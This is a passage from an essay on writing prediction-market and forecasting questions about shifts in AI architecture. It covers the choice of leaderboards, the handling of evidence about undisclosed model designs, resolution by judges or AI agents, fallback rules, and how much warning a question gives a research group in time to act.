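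The first comparison is fairly easy, because several developers of open-weight models release the pre-trained "base" version alongside the finished one, and anyone can test both. The second comparison is rare, because a network without pre-training almost never writes an answer that earns a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of randomly writing a particular five-token answer is 1 in 10²⁵. AlphaZero avoided this problem because even players who move at random finish their games, and one of them sometimes wins. Theory can't yet replace the second comparison. According to *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), how pre-training shapes a final model's success is poorly understood.

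A weaker version of the experiment looks affordable. Researchers could pre-train three copies of a network on 100%, 10% and 1% of the same text, give each the same reinforcement learning, and publish the final scores. A question writer could ask whether anyone will show, with a model of at least a billion weights, that the 10% copy scores within two points of the 100% copy on a named benchmark.

Developers could also keep pre-training but drop the human text. Manifold's *Will any widely used LLM be pre-trained with abstract synthetic data* covers pre-training before 2030, and defines the data as the output of an algorithm that fits in less than 100 megabytes, such as one that writes random programs and runs them. The size limit is well chosen because 100 megabytes hold only 50 million weights at two bytes each, which prevents anyone from passing off a large language model's writings as abstract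 data. But the criteria set no minimum amount, so mixing 0.1% of such data into ordinary text would apparently be enough for a Yes. The market's 72% probability, in a copy from October 29, 2025, is therefore poor evidence that human text is becoming dispensable.

### Beating language models at a named task

A third option is to ask whether a system with no language training will beat the best language models at a named general task. Evidence for this is the easiest to find, because a company with an unusual design has a strong incentive to advertise its scores. The task is hard to choose, though. Most tasks that are general enough to be interesting come with written instructions, which such a system can't read, and tests without words tend to be narrow.

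ARC-AGI, a 2019 set of visual puzzles that people solve by working out an unstated rule, is one attempt to avoid this problem. In August 2026 the company Pathway published a paper testing its BDH-CQ model on the puzzles. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes the model's reasoning as nonverbal and reports the researchers' claim that it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. A question writer would have to decide in advance whether a lower running cost counts as winning. The criteria should also name the version of the benchmark, since later versions are harder.

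A question about a shift away from language models should require success in several domains. Specialized programs have been better than language models at chess for as long as language models have existed, so the answer to whether a non-language system will beat them at "an important task" is already yes, and the question has no value of information. It would be much more surprising if one trained system, without retraining, beat the best language model at four out of five tasks from unrelated fields. The language model should have its usual tools, such as a chess program or a physics simulator, because a rival that wins only when tools are banned is unlikely to replace it.

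### "High-impact" research on data needs

Models may also come to learn from far less text. Gu points out in *More learning, less data* that training a model takes trillions of tokens, while a person becomes reasonably intelligent on orders of magnitude fewer. A learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given level. Metaculus' *Will high-impact research on reducing the sample complexity of Large Language Model* (2023) asks whether such research on pre-training will be "forthcoming before 2026".

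The question opened on January 7, 2023, and was due to close on December 31, 2025. The Metaculus forecast was 65% on December 27, 2024, with 31 forecasters, and 50% on November 19, 2025, with 33 forecasters and six of the question's 156 weeks left. If forecasters had expected qualifying research to arrive at a steady rate, with a 50% chance over the whole period, the chance for the last six weeks would have been less than 3%. So the 50% can't have been mainly about discoveries still to come. More likely, forecasters didn't know whether papers already published would count as "high-impact", and some had probably not updated their forecasts for a long time.

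"High-impact" could mean a thousand citations, use by a leading laboratory, or a tenfold cut in the data a model needs, and the title doesn't specify which. The question is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2027, a year after closing. The delay gives a paper from late 2025 time to become influential, but forecasters may therefore have been predicting how well regarded a paper would become.

Manifold's *Will there be a more sample-efficient pretraining algorithm than next token prediction* relies mostly on thresholds. The new method must predict unseen text better than next-token prediction does when trained on the same amount of data, and its advantage must be projected to hold in training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations and 15 trillion tokens. Someone must also use the method to train a model at least as good as GPT-4, and the market's creator will wait until July 2027 for that to happen.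 The market was at 43% in a copy of the page from July 13, 2025.

These criteria are far better but still have gaps. They require the machine learning community to accept the method as "broadly superior", so the answer still depends partly on reputation. They also describe 10²⁶ operations as roughly the training budget of the 400-billion-weight Llama 3, but 6 × 400 billion weights × 15 trillion training tokens is only 3.6 × 10²⁵. A method that overtakes next-token prediction between those two figures would meet the criteria by the stated number but not by the comparison with Llama.

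An even more exact Manifold market concerns the exponent β from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how models improve with size and data. In the study's formula, the part of a model's error due to limited data is B / D^β, where D is the amount of training data. Halving this part takes 16 times as much text when β is 0.25, and about 8.7 times as much when β is 0.32. The market resolves Yes if a new study's best estimate of β is above 0.320. The threshold is unambiguous, but the creator still decides, at their "sole discretion", whether the new study's training text is similar enough to the original study's.

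Even a clear question about how much data training requires might be a weak indicator of a paradigm shift. If developers found a way to train on a tenth of the text, their models would still learn from human writing, and the monitoring group could continue its work unchanged.

### Is it a language model?

Several systems from 2026 show how hard it can be to say what counts as a language model. One is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September. A user sends Jev text and questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer within half a second. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes a new architecture, a way of producing all the answers in parallel, and a training method that rewards accurate probabilities. Almeida also writes that Jev "gives up string generation", meaning that it doesn't write text.

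A definition that requires a language model to write text would exclude Jev, but an ordinary language model also produces only probabilities, and a separate program picks each token. *Kev-9B* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that needs checking because a language model wrote it, describes a developer who used this fact to build a slow, expensive chatbot by repeatedly asking Jev which character should come next. According to the same post, Jared Palmer added a small output component to Qwen language models to build an open imitation of Jev that came within a few percentage points of its accuracy. This suggests that a text-trained model can do most of what Jev does, though it doesn't prove that TypeSafe built Jev this way.

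A definition based on training would probably count Jev as a language model, but TypeSafe hasn't released enough information to confirm this. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) notes that Jev has no model card or published weights. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) mentions a tool for comparing Jev with "other language models", which implies that Jev is one.

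Jev's success so far is also narrow. In TypeSafe's own tests of four business workflows, Jev tied with Claude Sonnet 5 at 67.8% for about a three-hundredth of the cost, while the best model reached 74.1%. TypeSafe's staff wrote the workflows, and two other AI models produced the reference answers. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* recommends Jev for judgments that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and according to Botmonster Tech, the documentation lists counting and arithmetic as things Jev can't do. One customer, a recruitment company, uses Jev to cut 6,000 candidates per job to 2,000, whom a second model then reviews more closely.

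If Jev caused the question to resolve Yes, that would be a false alarm for the monitoring group. Jev has no chain of thought to read, but TypeSafe tells developers to break longer problems into small questions and combine the answers in ordinary code, which people can inspect.

Accelerated Understanding's model is easier to classify. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company trained it to predict physical events in space and time, using neural operators in place of a transformer. A neural operator takes in a quantity that varies from place to place, such as temperature, and returns another. In the standard form, one layer computes at every point x

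u′(x) = σ( W u(x) + ∫ κ(x, y) u(y) dy )

where u is the quantity, W and κ are learned, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The integral lets each point draw on every other point, much as attention does for tokens. Because κ depends on positions and not on a particular grid, the same layer can work on coarse or fine data.

The company says the model handled five trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about five million times what leading language models can take. The units differ, so this comparison doesn't show a general advance. If each piece is a measurement at one point, five trillion would fill a cube with about 17,000 points along each side, and neighboring points in a physical system usually have nearly the same values. The model isn't a language model under any reasonable definition, and it may be very useful for chip design and weather forecasts. But it would be wrong to resolve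 a question about general AI based on this model, since the company built it for physics and not for understanding language.

World models, which Yann LeCun's and Fei-Fei Li's companies are developing, will be harder to classify if they succeed. A developer might train one network on both video and text. Comparing the number of training tokens from each could mislead, because a few seconds of video can become thousands of tokens, so video could dominate the count even if the model learned most of its useful knowledge from text. A better test might be whether the part of the system that chooses its actions began as a network pre-trained mainly on text. Under that test, Palmer's imitation of Jev would count as a language model and the physics model would not. Jev's classification would remain undecided, so the criteria need a default answer for systems whose makers don't disclose how that part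 was trained.

### What forecasts about companies reveal

A seemingly simpler question is whether a company that rejects language models will reach the front of the field. In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimates when six new laboratories will first have a frontier model. It defines this as a model in the top five of a recognized index or, if the laboratory releases nothing, one that reporting and independent experts credibly place at that level. Its ranges for these dates run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

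| Laboratory | Approach | Median date | Range | Computing power, end of 2028 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | April 2031 | Nov 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight models | Oct 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines | Products and mid-tier models | Jan 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience | Oct 2036 | Aug 2029 to never | 0.16 GW |
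| Discovery Loop | Automated research | Jan 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | World models | June 2039 | Sept 2030 to never | 0.028 GW |

The two laboratories that openly reject the language-model approach, Ineffable and AMI, have late forecast dates. AMI also has very little computing power, but a lack of computing power can't explain Ineffable's late date, because Ineffable has a higher forecast for computing power than Reflection and a median date five years later. FutureSearch attributes Ineffable's date to how long such a laboratory will need to produce something leaderboards can measure. It makes a similar point about AMI, whose success, if LeCun is right, would barely show up in these forecasts. The dates therefore depend partly on what leaderboards can measure.

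FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six companies has anything serious, and regards investment in those six as a bet that language models will plateau. If that view is wrong, the late dates for Ineffable and AMI could also be wrong.

A Yes on one of these questions would be weak evidence about which method produced the model. FutureSearch gives AMI a 10% chance of having a frontier model by September 2030, but that presumably includes some chance that the company gives up on world models and trains a language model instead. A No would be just as ambiguous, because AMI could run out of money while Google reached the frontier with its own world models.

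A company's rise in a model ranking does not necessarily indicate a new training method. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* gives a 6% chance that any model from Thinking Machines will enter the top 10 of the Artificial Analysis index before 2028. The company's current model, Inkling, is a language model, and its successor could reach first place without any change of paradigm. Inkling scores about 25, and the top 10 requires about 52. The index also lists the same leading models several times, at different levels of reasoning effort, so a company could make the fourth-best model in the world and still miss the top 10.

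A question about a company is more useful if it asks directly about the company's training method. David Silver calls human data a fossil fuel, so a writer could ask whether the first system that Ineffable describes in a technical report will start from a network pre-trained on human text. That question could resolve years before the company appears on any leaderboard. A Yes would be striking, because even a laboratory founded to build systems that learn from experience would have found human text too useful to give up. Since a No would show only that the company had kept to its plan, the writer should add a second question on whether the same system beats the best language models at several unrelated tasks.

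## Deciding which model counts, what evidence settles the question and who judges

A question can define "transformer" or "latent reasoning" well and still be impossible to settle, because someone also has to pick the model it applies to, find out how that model works and announce the answer. The criteria should cover each of these steps and what happens if one fails.

### Picking the leader

In the Frankle–Rush wager, as Manifold reproduces it, Transformers have to be the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks", so the result doesn't depend on a single leading model or one lucky score. But the bettors would need a list of tasks to count. In 2022 an obvious choice would have been Papers With Code, a website with 1,500 leaderboards. According to Coursera, the site shut down in July 2025, a year and a half before the bet ends.

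A long list of benchmarks also favors the older architecture, because developers stop testing new models on old benchmarks and those records stay with whichever model set them. If a list has 1,000 benchmarks and developers still use 50 of them, a new architecture could win all 50 and hold only 5% of the records. The choice of list matters less when one architecture dominates. For example, Dubach cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that checked the ten best models on every major benchmark and found only transformers.

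A named leaderboard is easier to check. Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?* gives the rules of a Polymarket question on whether a diffusion language model will get the highest score on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rules specify the page, the column and a setting called style control, which adjusts scores for the effect of answer length and formatting on votes. They need to specify the setting because it can change which model ranks first. Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* describes a market on the same leaderboard with style control switched off. That market breaks ties in rank by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release.

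Small differences can decide these questions. According to FutureSearch's 2026 forecast for open-weight models, Claude Fable 5 led the Arena's text leaderboard in mid-2026 with a score of 1507, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, was around 27th with 1471. On the Elo scale, which the Arena borrowed from chess, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-ranked model's answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−36/400)) ≈ 0.55

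So a voter who compared the first model with the 27th would choose the 27th about 45% of the time. The Polymarket question resolves Yes if a diffusion model leads "at any point", so one noisy day could be enough. FutureSearch's question is much less sensitive to noise because it requires an open-weight model to lead on at least 25% of the days in 2027, or 92 days.

The leaderboard a question names can also change which network a resolver examines when checking the design of the leading open-weight model. The Artificial Analysis index had Claude Fable 5 in first place too, but its best open-weight model was GLM-5.2 rather than GLM-5.1.

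Julian Schulz's Manifold markets on neuralese cover the "3-5 best models" by consensus of the AI community. They include models that a laboratory uses only internally, if it uses them for real work and not just for testing. Including these models is good for early warning, though outsiders will often know little about them. The range of three to five is a flaw, because if only the fourth-best model used neuralese, the market on whether any leading model does would resolve Yes with a cutoff of five and No with a cutoff of three.

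Other creators choose the leader themselves. Matthew Barnett's market on Manifold relies on benchmark results, personal experience and how general a model's abilities are. In an earlier Manifold market on latent reasoning, Caleb Biddulph looks mainly at FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before making a final judgment. A creator can disregard a model that topped a leaderboard by exploiting its scoring, which a mechanical rule can't do. But traders have to predict the creator's opinion of models that don't exist yet.

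The top five on a named index is probably the best choice for the monitoring group, which cares about the systems that matter in practice and little about which of them is slightly ahead. The criteria should count each company once, however many entries it has on the index.

### What happened when a leaderboard closed

Oleg Eterevsky's question on when a non-transformer will become the best open-source language model depends on the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face. This was a sensible choice in 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that developers had been publishing scores without the code needed to reproduce them, so the company began running every model on the same questions in the same order. More than two million people visited the leaderboard in ten months.

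It closed around March 13, 2025. That day, a user named Quazim0t0 thanked the team for offering it for so long, and on March 14 another user, burtenshaw, called it "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

Eterevsky's criteria on Manifold call for "another similar ranking" if Hugging Face "disappears or falls into obscurity". Hugging Face has done neither, but its leaderboard no longer accepts new models, so if the criteria are read literally, no new model can ever take first place. A sensible resolver would switch to another ranking, but it isn't obvious which one. Of the four that burtenshaw recommended, one ranks models that handle images, one ranks reward models (which grade other models' answers) and one ranks agents. The fourth, Chatbot Arena, ranks general language models, but it includes closed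 ones and uses votes instead of fixed tests.

A copy from November 24, 2025, eight months after the closure, shows the market still open with the same criteria. It gave a 20% chance that a non-transformer would take first place by the end of 2025 and 60% by the end of 2026. The comments discussed how much computation attention needs on long texts, and none mentioned a replacement ranking. Those probabilities therefore combined a forecast about architecture with a guess about which ranking Eterevsky would use.

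The leaderboard had also changed while it was running. Hugging Face replaced its tests in June 2024 because scores had bunched together near the top. In February 2025, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the company rescored 3,751 submissions because its grading program had rejected correct math answers in an unexpected format. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The leading model could have differed between two questions that used the leaderboard a month apart, even if nobody had released a new model.

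Writers sometimes name a source without checking that it still works. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* lists the Open LLM Leaderboard among its sources, although Claude Opus 4.5 came out eight months after the leaderboard closed. The question also lists Chatbot Arena and Artificial Analysis, so it can still resolve, but it doesn't specify which to follow if they conflict.

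### Evidence about a secret design

If a model's weights are public, anyone can download the files and count its attention layers. *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, by Raschka, makes this easier with diagrams and fact sheets for 111 models. The developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such details, so a question about the best model in the world needs a rule for judging weaker evidence.

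The Polymarket question on diffusion models accepts only official documents and developers' statements. Barnett's market will not resolve until information about the architecture is available, which may take a long time. Another of Barnett's questions, Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, accepts "credible reports or academic publications". Fabien Roger plans to use informed speculation to resolve *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text*.

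The September 2026 reports that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra are a good test of these rules. OpenAI's chief scientist responded with a statement about the model's depth that neither confirmed nor ruled out looping. The table shows what each rule would imply for a question on whether Astra is looped.

| Accepted evidence | Answer for Astra | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements only | No | Misses a change that the developer keeps secret |
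| Wait for disclosure | None yet | May never produce an answer |
| Credible reports | Probably yes | Accepts a leak that turns out to be wrong |
| Informed speculation | Depends on the judge | Assumes that new models resemble old ones |

Roger's rule works well for familiar systems. For example, the criteria would count GPT-4 writing 10,000 tokens as primarily using text, even though OpenAI never published the model's full design. But people who speculate about a new model usually start from the previous one, so their guesses are least reliable just after a real change, when researchers most need the answer.

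Traders already accept a good deal of speculation. Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* resolved on January 1, 2026, in favor of a model from OpenAI's GPT series. The option "Transformer-based architecture" resolved Yes, but "Over 1T parameters" resolved N/A, which cancels the bets. The resolver presumably treated the architecture as common knowledge and the size as a secret. This was reasonable at the time, but if OpenAI had switched architectures without saying so, the architecture option would probably still have resolved Yes.

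A writer can avoid the problem by covering only open-weight models. The Manifold question about opaque reasoning did this for 2025. For it to resolve Yes, someone had to link to two standard benchmarks on which an open-weight model with illegible reasoning beat every open-weight model that reasoned legibly. The creator promised to investigate such claims, usually within a week.

A question about open-weight models gives much better evidence, but about a less important group of models. On the Artificial Analysis index in mid-2026, the best open-weight model scored 51 and the leader scored 60, according to FutureSearch. Such a question could overstate a shift among the leading closed models, because developers with less computing power have more reason to replace compute-intensive attention layers, which may make hybrids more common among open-weight models. It could also miss a shift. If the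 reports about Astra are correct, looping is a change at a leading company that the question would not detect. Researchers should treat the question as an indicator for the closed models, with its own p1 and p0, and not as a substitute for asking about them.

### How default rules change a probability

Sometimes nobody outside the company will know the answer, and the default rule then has a large effect on the price. Suppose forecasters agree that the leading model on a certain date has a 10% chance of not being a transformer. They expect its developer to disclose the architecture 60% of the time if it is new, because novelty is good advertising, but only 20% of the time if it is a transformer. The chances are then 6% for a disclosed new architecture, 4% for an undisclosed new architecture, 18% for a disclosed transformer and 72% for an undisclosed transformer.

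| If the design stays secret | Price of "not a transformer" |
|---|---|
| Count the model as a transformer | 6% |
| Cancel all bets | 25% |
| Count the model as new | 82% |

If secrecy cancels the bets, traders get their money back in those cases and can ignore them. The price is then 25%, because new architectures make up a quarter of the 24% of cases with disclosure. If developers disclosed new architectures only 10% of the time, to keep rivals from copying them, the price would be about 5%. Forecasters with the same 10% belief could therefore produce any of these prices.

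A better question makes "not disclosed" a separate outcome. In the example, the market would show 18% for a disclosed transformer, 6% for a disclosed alternative and 76% for no disclosure. A research group could combine these probabilities with its own view of what companies hide. Manifold already supports questions with several options.

Ties raise a similar problem. Leo Gao's Manifold question on whether transformers will still be the state of the art by 2026 resolves Yes if the result is too close to call, because a tie would mean that nothing has clearly surpassed them. The market was at 97% in a copy from December 14, 2025, less than three weeks before it was due to close. That price could have combined an 80% chance of a clear lead for transformers with a 17% chance of a tie. A group that wants early warning would want to know that a rival had drawn level, but a Yes resolution would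 not distinguish a tie from a clear lead. Polymarket's question on diffusion models instead counts a tie for first place as a win for the challenger.

Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art for language* (2020) was at 94%, with 66 forecasters, in a copy from November 3, 2025, four weeks before its deadline. The official outcomes of this question and Gao's are unconfirmed, and a high probability just before the deadline doesn't confirm an outcome, so neither should be counted in a track record as a correct Yes.

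Yes was still the natural answer to both questions. The survey that Dubach cites found only transformers near the top of the major benchmarks, and the FrontierMath market resolved in favor of a transformer the day before Gao's was due to close. "Transformer derived" also covers most hybrids. But the leading models were closed, so a resolver would have had to rely partly on the same common knowledge as in the FrontierMath market. If the leading model had used an undisclosed alternative architecture, both questions could easily have resolved incorrectly.

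### One person, a panel or an AI

A single creator knows what the question was meant to capture and can answer traders quickly. Biddulph commented that models with a repeated block would probably count, after looking at a paper "at a quick glance". The question's criteria on Manifold now include an AI-written summary of that comment, under which such models "will count". Traders who read only the criteria would not know how tentative the original answer was. Creators should check that these summaries don't turn a tentative answer into a firm rule.

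A creator who bets on the question also has a reason to interpret it in their own favor. Biddulph and Eterevsky both promise not to trade in their own markets. A single judge may also be unavailable when the question needs to be resolved, especially if the deadline is distant. Roger's market, for example, is open until 2100.

Without clear criteria, a resolver may have to invent a method at the end. Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?* was to resolve to a percentage based on output, use and prestige. After the deadline, the user ian proposed 25%, which was open models' 30% share of the tokens generated through one service, minus five points for lower prestige. A trader replied that this felt a little arbitrary. The market eventually resolved at 7%, so 100 Yes shares paid 7 mana instead of the 25 they would have paid under the proposal.

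A panel reduces the influence of one person's opinion. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a majority is right 97.2% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A panel of three judges helps less if all three rely on the same mistaken leak. A panel should have an odd number of members. Frankle and Rush are in effect a panel of two with opposite interests, and their wager doesn't name anyone to decide if they disagree.

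AI systems can now resolve many questions cheaply. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,499 questions that their AI system had written, mostly about politics, economics and law. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. They disagreed on 8.7% of the questions, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. A human expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors: a wrong Yes, a wrong No and two questions that the system should have canceled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

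The missed cancellations are the most worrying errors for questions about secret designs. The expert found three questions in the sample that had no valid answer because the required data was unavailable, and the system caught only one. On their own, the three Gemini agents would not have canceled any of the 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. If the criteria required official documents on a closed model's architecture, such an agent might accept a blog post's confident claim instead. The agents also had trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened, which a No resolution often requires. For example, a lack of news about a company using latent reasoning is weak evidence that it doesn't.

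The 4.9% also comes from questions that Bosse and colleagues chose because they were easy to resolve. They started with 14,073 drafts and kept about a tenth, after other AI agents had checked whether each draft was clear and whether an AI could settle it. All of the questions were due to resolve within about three months of being written. Few of Manifold's questions about AI architecture would pass such a filter, so their error rate would probably be higher. The team estimates that 3.9% of its questions need canceling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, but the interval for the 3.9% reaches 8.4%, and many Metaculus questions run for years.

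An AI can also misread the criteria. In Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, an automated trader called Terminator2 bought Yes because Mamba-3, a state-space design from March 2026, appeared to meet all three conditions. Terminator2 listed the conditions as a non-transformer architecture, parity on standard benchmarks and adoption by independent laboratories. The actual criteria don't include adoption, but they do require the model to be significantly better than earlier language models in some important way, which Terminator2 left out. Another trader advised it to recheck the criteria.

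AI systems have made similar mistakes when writing questions. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes a test in which the forecasting company Good Judgment gave four leading chatbots a detailed prompt for questions on the war in Ukraine. Claude set a 50% threshold for changes in sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and Gemini's rules about sources were inconsistent. Bosse and colleagues got better results, partly because their system used separate agents to research, rewrite and reject drafts, but outside forecasters still judged 12 of 149 finished questions ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

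A group with 20 questions about AI paradigms has little need to automate the final decision. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study averaged 13 minutes per question with AI help, so 20 similar questions would take under four and a half hours. Questions about secret architectures would take longer, but AI agents could collect the evidence and three people could decide.

### An order of fallbacks

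Some questions include a backup plan. If Chatbot Arena is unavailable at the deadline, the Polymarket question on diffusion models uses the rankings published before it went offline. Orrery's *Will OpenAI have a #1 AI model by June 30?* describes a market that stays open until the leaderboard returns, and uses "another credible source" if it never does. Neither plan would have worked for Eterevsky's question, because Hugging Face's leaderboard stayed online after it stopped accepting models. Even if it had gone offline, the first plan would have based the answer on rankings from March 2025, and the second would not have specified which new source to use.

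The following order deals with these failures:

1. Use a named leaderboard, with its settings and the date specified, and save a copy that day. New versions from the same operator count.
2. If the operator announces its retirement, or it adds no new models for 60 days, use a second named leaderboard with the same restrictions on which models count.
3. To establish the chosen model's design, use its weights or technical report. If there are none, use a direct statement from the developer, and after that, news reports based on at least two separate sources.
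4. If the evidence is still unclear, three named judges decide by majority, and they may choose "not known".
5. "Not known" is a separate outcome and never counts as Yes or No.

For Eterevsky's question, the second rule would have taken effect in March 2025. If the backup had been Chatbot Arena, limited to open-weight models, the model to judge in mid-2026 would have been GLM-5.1, and anyone could have checked its design from its weights. The provision for new versions is necessary because Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests in June 2024. A rule that excluded any source whose tests had changed would have excluded the leaderboard nine months early, while it was still a good source.

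The judges would probably have to decide Astra's case, because there are no public weights and the chief scientist's statement fits both possibilities. They would need to determine whether the news reports came from separate sources. If they couldn't tell, the question would resolve as "not known", which is more accurate than the No that a rule based on official statements would give.

A second leaderboard can also close. If each had a 20% chance of closing before the deadline, and the closures were independent, the chance of both closing would be 4%. The risk is higher in practice because leaderboards tend to fail for the same reasons, such as tests becoming too easy for new models. A writer can reduce the risk by choosing two leaderboards with different operators and methods, for example one based on votes and one on fixed tests. The two may then rank different models first, but the order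 of the rules determines which leaderboard to follow.

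## Making questions resolve early enough to act on

Even a question with clear criteria and good judges can resolve too late to be useful. Many of the questions above are about the world's best models, and a new design tends to appear in those models last. One trader on Leo Gao's Manifold market bet on transformers because they expected that laboratories would not spend the resources for a large training run on a new architecture.

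### Calculating lead time

Lead time is the time between a question's signal and the moment when the change matters for research. A new design usually goes through several stages before a question about the best models can resolve. Researchers publish a small-scale result, a developer releases a competitive open model, a leading company deploys the design, outsiders find out, and a resolver announces the answer. For the monitoring group, the change matters from the day a leading company deploys it, so

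lead time = deployment date − (date of the event in the question + disclosure delay + resolution delay)

Suppose the small-scale result comes in month 0, the open model in month 12 and the deployment in month 24. Papers and open models are public immediately, and a resolver needs a month to check each one. Outsiders don't learn how the deployed model works until six months after deployment, and the resolver then needs three more to check it.

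The group needs four months to hire people, four to learn the new design and ten to finish a first project, or 18 months in total. Its results have full value if they are ready by month 24. Their value falls steadily with further delay, reaching zero at month 48, because companies settle on their own safeguards.

| Event in the question | Answer arrives | Lead time | Results ready | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
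| Small-scale result | Month 1 | 23 months | Month 19 | 100% |
| Competitive open model | Month 13 | 11 months | Month 31 | 71% |
| Deployment by a leading company | Month 33 | −9 months | Month 51 | 0% |

A question about deployment can't have a positive lead time under this definition, since nobody can confirm a deployment before it happens. Even if disclosure and resolution were immediate, the group would finish in month 42 with 25% of the value left.

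Disclosure before deployment would help a little more. A company can calculate Redwood Research's depth measure before it trains a model. If it published the number six months before deployment and the resolver still took three months, 38% of the value would remain. Companies don't yet publish it. In September 2026, Redwood Research still found it unclear why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, though a deeper architecture would fit the public evidence.

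### How long two earlier changes took

The transformer paper of June 2017 reported record scores on two translation benchmarks, so a question about translation records would have resolved almost immediately. A question about language tasks in general would have taken longer, because a recurrent model, ELMo, still set records on six tasks in February 2018. OpenAI's first GPT, a transformer, followed in June, and Google's BERT, another transformer, set records on 11 tasks in October. If someone had repeated the Frankle–Rush wager every January 1, transformers would probably have first won in 2019, about 19 months after the paper.

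Researchers added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and Google began using such a network in its translation service in September 2016. A question on whether a deployed service would use attention as an added part could therefore have resolved Yes nine months before anyone published a network that relied on attention entirely.

The recent move toward hybrids began in December 2023 with Mamba, which youngju.dev (2026) describes as the first state-space model to match transformers at language modeling. According to The Frontair View's *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is*, a small Mamba model, with 3 billion weights, beat transformers of its size and matched some twice as large. AI21 Labs released Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion weights, in March 2024. The Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid with 456 billion in January 2025, and Qwen3.5 followed in early 2026.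 *What Comes After LLMs?* lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as another hybrid in use.

| Stage | Transformers | Months after first result | Hybrids | Months after first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strong result | June 2017 | 0 | December 2023 (Mamba) | 0 |
| Released general model | June 2018 (GPT) | 12 | March 2024 (Jamba) | 3 |
| Use by a leading developer | October 2019 (BERT in Google Search) | 28 | Early 2026 (Qwen3.5) | About 26 |
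| Best on most language tasks | October 2018 (BERT) | 16 | Not established | More than 35 |

A question about the state of the art would not have detected the second change. Twenty-two months after Mamba, the survey that Dubach cites, apparently *The End of Transformers?* (2025), still found only transformers at the top. Since then, secrecy around the best closed models would have prevented a clear answer. A question about the first open hybrid with at least 50 billion weights would have resolved in March 2024, almost two years before Qwen3.5.

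Developers also test new designs on their own smaller models. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, a hybrid with 80 billion weights, about five months before Qwen3.5. Moonshot published Kimi Linear in October 2025 and had released the far larger Kimi K3 by the following September. Questions about these trial models would have given five to eleven months' warning of each company's flagship. That is less than the 18 months the invented group needs, but a company's own trial is much better evidence of its plans than another laboratory's paper.

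### Does a long question warn people before it resolves?

A group can act before a question resolves if the forecast moves first. Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question on whether "transformer derived" architectures would still be the state of the art in language modeling was open from July 2020 to December 2025. Its forecast rose steadily toward the end. Forecasters may have learned something about transformers, but the forecast should also have risen because less time was left for a rival to appear.

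The effect of the deadline is easy to estimate. Suppose a rival is equally likely to take over on any day. If the forecast is 85% with 407 days left, then with t days left and no news it should be

0.85^(t/407)

The table compares this with the forecast in four copies of the page. The last column adds a fixed 5% chance of a No for reasons that don't become less likely with time, such as an unexpected reading of "transformer derived".

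| Date | Days left | Forecast | Deadline alone | Deadline and 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 20, 2024 | 407 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| January 21, 2025 | 314 | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| August 20, 2025 | 103 | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| November 3, 2025 | 28 | 94% | 99% | 94% |

The first figure is from Barnett's *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, and the later ones are from copies that Metaculus served in 2025. The August date is slightly uncertain because the page header on that copy gives November 14. But that copy shows 65 forecasters and the November 3 copy shows 66, so August is more likely.

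The forecast rose less than the approaching deadline alone would explain. Taken literally, a 6% chance of No with four weeks left means that a takeover had become more than five times as likely per day as it had been a year earlier, which hardly anyone can have believed. A constant 5% doubt about how the question would be resolved fits the forecasts much better. That figure was chosen to fit only four data points, so the fit is weak evidence, but the rise from 85% to 94% can be explained without any news about AI. Some forecasters may also have left old forecasts in place.

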